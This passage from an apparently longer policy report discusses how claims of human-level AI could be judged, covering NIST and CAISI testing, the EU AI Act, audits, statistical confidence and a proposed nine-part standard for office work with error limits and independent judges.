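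For the conversation and the model car, the second question requires only one successful demonstration. Suppose a robot assembles the car correctly in 10% of attempts. A developer who films 20 attempts has an 88% chance of recording at least one success. A film of that success would meet the rules, which don't require the developer to report the failures.

Even a system that passed all eight tests might be unable to keep a company's accounts. The tests sample several abilities, as the ten tasks in Marcus and Brundage's bet do, but none covers the work a person does over days or weeks.

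### What official testers look for

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has the access and some of the tests needed to judge AI ability. Its AI centre, CAISI, tests software engineering, general reasoning and mathematics, as well as dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026). Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let CAISI test models before release. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and developers often supplied models with their safeguards reduced or removed.

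That kind of access is useful when evaluators are looking for dangerous capabilities, because they want to see the most a model can do, and one success in many attempts is a warning. To support a claim that a system works dependably, they need to test the product customers use, at its normal settings, and count how often it fails. Removing the safeguards may reveal that a model can break into a network, but it provides little evidence about how well the finished product would process a month of invoices.

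NIST's guidance on benchmarks is more directly relevant to claims of ability, though it is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft until the end of March 2026. The draft asks evaluators to state their objective, the ability they want to measure and how people will use the results, according to Executive Gov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers told NIST about their findings on agents' reliability.

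NIST's *New Report* introduces a companion publication on statistics. Executive Gov explains that this publication distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on similar questions in general. If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, its accuracy on that set is 90%. If the 100 are a random sample of a larger group, its accuracy on the whole group could plausibly be from 83% to 94%. A claim of AGI depends on accuracy on the larger group, because the claim is about more than the 100 questions tested.

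International guidance from a network of public AI-testing bodies, NAAIMES (2026), does not cover how to interpret results, and it leaves most of the special problems of testing agents, including their reliability, to other documents. Someone judging a claim about unsupervised office work would need guidance on both. In August, NIST (2026) asked for comments on another draft, both from people who write evaluation reports and from people who use them, such as procurement specialists.

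Two of NIST's programmes come closer to testing ordinary usefulness. One, which is starting with models that handle both images and text, keeps the test data hidden from models and their developers (PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*). In the other, CAISI helps the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the government, test AI tools in real federal work. Such tests could provide good evidence of how well AI does office work, but their purpose is to help agencies choose tools. The GSA did not answer when FedScoop asked whether it would publish the results (*GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*).

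By October 2026, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the change followed an executive order directing agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications. The new wording is therefore not evidence that any system has become superintelligent.

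### Standards, audits and evaluators inside the companies

The EU's AI Act regulates high-risk systems by their intended use, such as sorting emergency patients, and does not require tests of general ability. Before selling such a system, the provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements. Providers can usually assess this themselves, though some biometric systems need an outside body. European standards organisations are writing the technical details, and a provider who follows the finished standards will be presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. Providers must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions, so the Act covers performance claims, but only for the declared use.

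Ferrario points out that the Act has no test of its own for whether two systems in use at the same time count as the same system, a gap that would also matter to a judge of AGI. In his example, a vendor offers two airports face-recognition systems built from the same models and charges much more for the faster one. Officials consider the systems the same because they are equally accurate and passengers have to queue anyway. On Ferrario's account, whether they are the same depends on whether speed was one of the vendor's commitments. By the same reasoning, a test of Astra in ChatGPT would cover a company's own Astra agent only if both had the same purpose and met the same commitments equally well.

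ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI work. An outside auditor can certify the organisation, but the certificate does not establish what any of its models can do.

State lawmakers have also focused on safety. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. In California, an early version of SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers' safety practices, and AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency. Rules for auditors could also make reports on a model's abilities more credible, but none of these measures creates a test for AGI.

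Six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. That month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

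Evaluators embedded in AI companies could have the best access of all if the companies let them see training records, activations and abandoned tests, which customers never get. Their job is to make development safer, but the same evidence would help settle whether an AI system has a claimed ability. Outsiders could rely on the evaluators' findings only if the evaluators were free to publish them without the company's consent.

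### What the standard has to settle before the test

*Beyond Benchmark Islands* proposes testing the whole system that people will use, including its instructions, tools, safeguards and human oversight. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, also argue that the test situations should represent those in which people will use it. They combine results from different situations in a weighted average:

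T(a) = (1/Z) Σ w(s) · m(a, s), summed over the situations s

Here m(a, s) is how well system *a* does in situation *s*, w(s) is the weight given to that situation, and Z is the total of the weights. Suppose a system succeeds in 99% of routine cases and 60% of emergencies. If emergencies get 5% of the weight, because that is how often they occur, the system scores 97%. If they get half the weight, because mistakes in them do more harm, it scores about 80%. Either choice may be reasonable, but a developer who chose after seeing the results could pick the one that gave the higher score.

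Qi and colleagues calculate five such scores, for reliability, robustness, safety, social and ethical conduct, and "operational integrity". The last includes recovering from failed tools and leaving a record that others can audit. They call one system better than another overall only if it is at least as good on all five and better on at least one. Otherwise, the choice depends on what the user needs.

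Their experiment shows why a standard also has to state a confidence level. In 24 test situations, their changes to one agent cut its violations from four (16.7%) to one (4.2%). A single violation in 24 is compatible with a true rate of up to 18%. The researchers then made the same changes to 13 systems and tested them in 100 situations, and all 13 improved. This is much better evidence that the changes help, but it does not establish how rare violations now are. Even a system with no failures in 100 independent trials could support a claim of only 97% reliability.

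Access and independence are hard to combine in one judge. Someone working inside OpenAI can see the most but depends on the company's cooperation, while a university researcher may be independent but see only the outputs. A standard can have embedded evaluators run and record the test while outsiders choose the tasks and mark the results.

### A model standard for human-level office work

The numbers in this example are choices that a real standard would have to justify.

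1. **The claim.** The developer names the occupations covered and one of the three levels of human review in the table below. The judge adds two more occupations and reveals them only when testing begins.
2. **The system.** The developer states the exact model version, settings, instructions, tools, permissions and harness. Customers must be able to buy the same system.
3. **The tasks.** The judge draws them at random from work that people completed in at least 20 organisations after the model's training ended. Neither the model nor the developer may have seen them. The judge reports rare, high-stakes tasks separately.
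4. **The comparison.** Qualified people do 500 of the tasks in each occupation with the same time and tools. Specialists mark the work without knowing who or what produced it. With 95% confidence, the system's share of acceptable work must be no more than five percentage points below theirs.
5. **Serious errors.** These are errors that break a law, exceed the system's permissions or cost more than a sum fixed in advance. The system must meet the limit in the table in every occupation.
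6. **Access.** The judge can read every action and all written reasoning. For work without review, the judge can also examine activations and training records, and the test includes 60 days of live work in which the system's decisions do not take effect.
7. **The judge.** No one who chooses tasks or marks results may have a financial interest in the developer or its competitors. The developer pays the same fee whatever the result. A separate panel hears appeals, with one member chosen by the developer, one by its critics and a third by those two.
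8. **Publication.** The judge publishes the plan before the test, and afterwards publishes every attempt, including abandoned ones, with a description of each serious error.
9. **Expiry.** A pass lasts for a year, and ends sooner if the system changes or its serious errors in use exceed the limit.

| Human review | Limit on serious errors | Test in each occupation |
|---|---|---|
| A person checks every output before use | Fewer than 5% of outputs | 500 tasks, at most 16 serious errors |
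| A person checks only outputs that the system marks as doubtful, which may be no more than 20% | Fewer than 1% of unmarked outputs | 500 unmarked outputs, at most 1 serious error |
| No one checks before the work takes effect | Fewer than 0.1% of outputs | 5,000 tasks, at most 1 serious error |

If the trials are independent, a system whose error rate is at or above the limit would pass each error test less than 5% of the time. A pass supports a claim only about the occupations tested. To make the claim for most office work, the developer would need passes in occupations that account for more than half of the hours people spend on office work.

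Using a small study made one version of the Turing test easier to pass. The five-point margin in the comparison prevents this. Suppose the system and the people both do acceptable work on 90% of tasks. With 100 tasks each, the system could still be about seven points worse than the people, which exceeds the margin, so it would fail. With 500 tasks each, it could be only about three points worse, so it would pass.

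The strictest limit may be lower than the error rate of many good employees. If professionals made serious errors on 0.5% of the same tasks, a judge could fairly set the limit at 0.5% for a claim of human-level work. A lower limit would still make sense where many copies of the system could make the same mistake at once.

The third level would also be expensive to test. Ten occupations would require 50,000 tasks. If each took 15 minutes to mark, marking alone would take 12,500 hours, or about seven years of one person's work. OpenAI could afford that, but a small company might have to claim fewer occupations or keep a person checking the output.

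### Whether a standard would be gamed, outdated or biased

Anyone who gains from passing a test has a reason to look for an easy way to pass it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* complains that prediction markets are always "gaming resolution criteria". Under the model standard, a developer might try to choose easy occupations or argue afterwards that an error was not serious. The surprise occupations and the fixed definition of a serious error make this harder, though some disputes would probably remain.

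Training for the test is less of a problem with real work than with puzzles. A developer who trains a system on thousands of sets of accounts to pass the accounting test may well make it better at accounting. But the result is misleading if taken as evidence of general ability, which is another reason to include occupations that the developer did not expect.

A fixed standard can also come to seem too easy. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, a friend of the writer suggests that most people in 1995 would have considered today's AI humanlike. Metaculus's first question (Anthony, 2020) originally asked about "artificial general intelligence" but now has a more modest title, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. Changing the title is better than quietly making the tests harder, because people can still see what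 a pass means. A standards body could likewise publish dated editions, so that a system that passed the 2027 edition would keep that result even if the 2030 edition were harder.

Setting the definition later avoids an outdated standard but gives the claimant too much freedom. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, want to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and say they will "define what that means" then. By that time, they will know what their system can do and could choose a definition it meets.

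Huxiu objects that the people who define AGI are also trying to build it. It discusses four definitions, from OpenAI, Chollet, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and says all four come from builders. Builders are well qualified to describe the technology, but they may favour the abilities that their own systems have or will soon acquire. Outsiders have interests too, since a critic who has spent years denying that AGI is close may prefer a test that no system will pass.

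The Microsoft agreement suggests a way to limit this bias, because the two companies wanted opposite verdicts. If each had chosen one panel member and those two had chosen a third, neither company could have controlled the result. The same method could be used to choose who writes an AGI standard, with employers and workers represented as well as developers and critics. The writers would still disagree about how many errors to allow in unsupervised work, but they would have to settle on a number before anyone knew which systems would pass.
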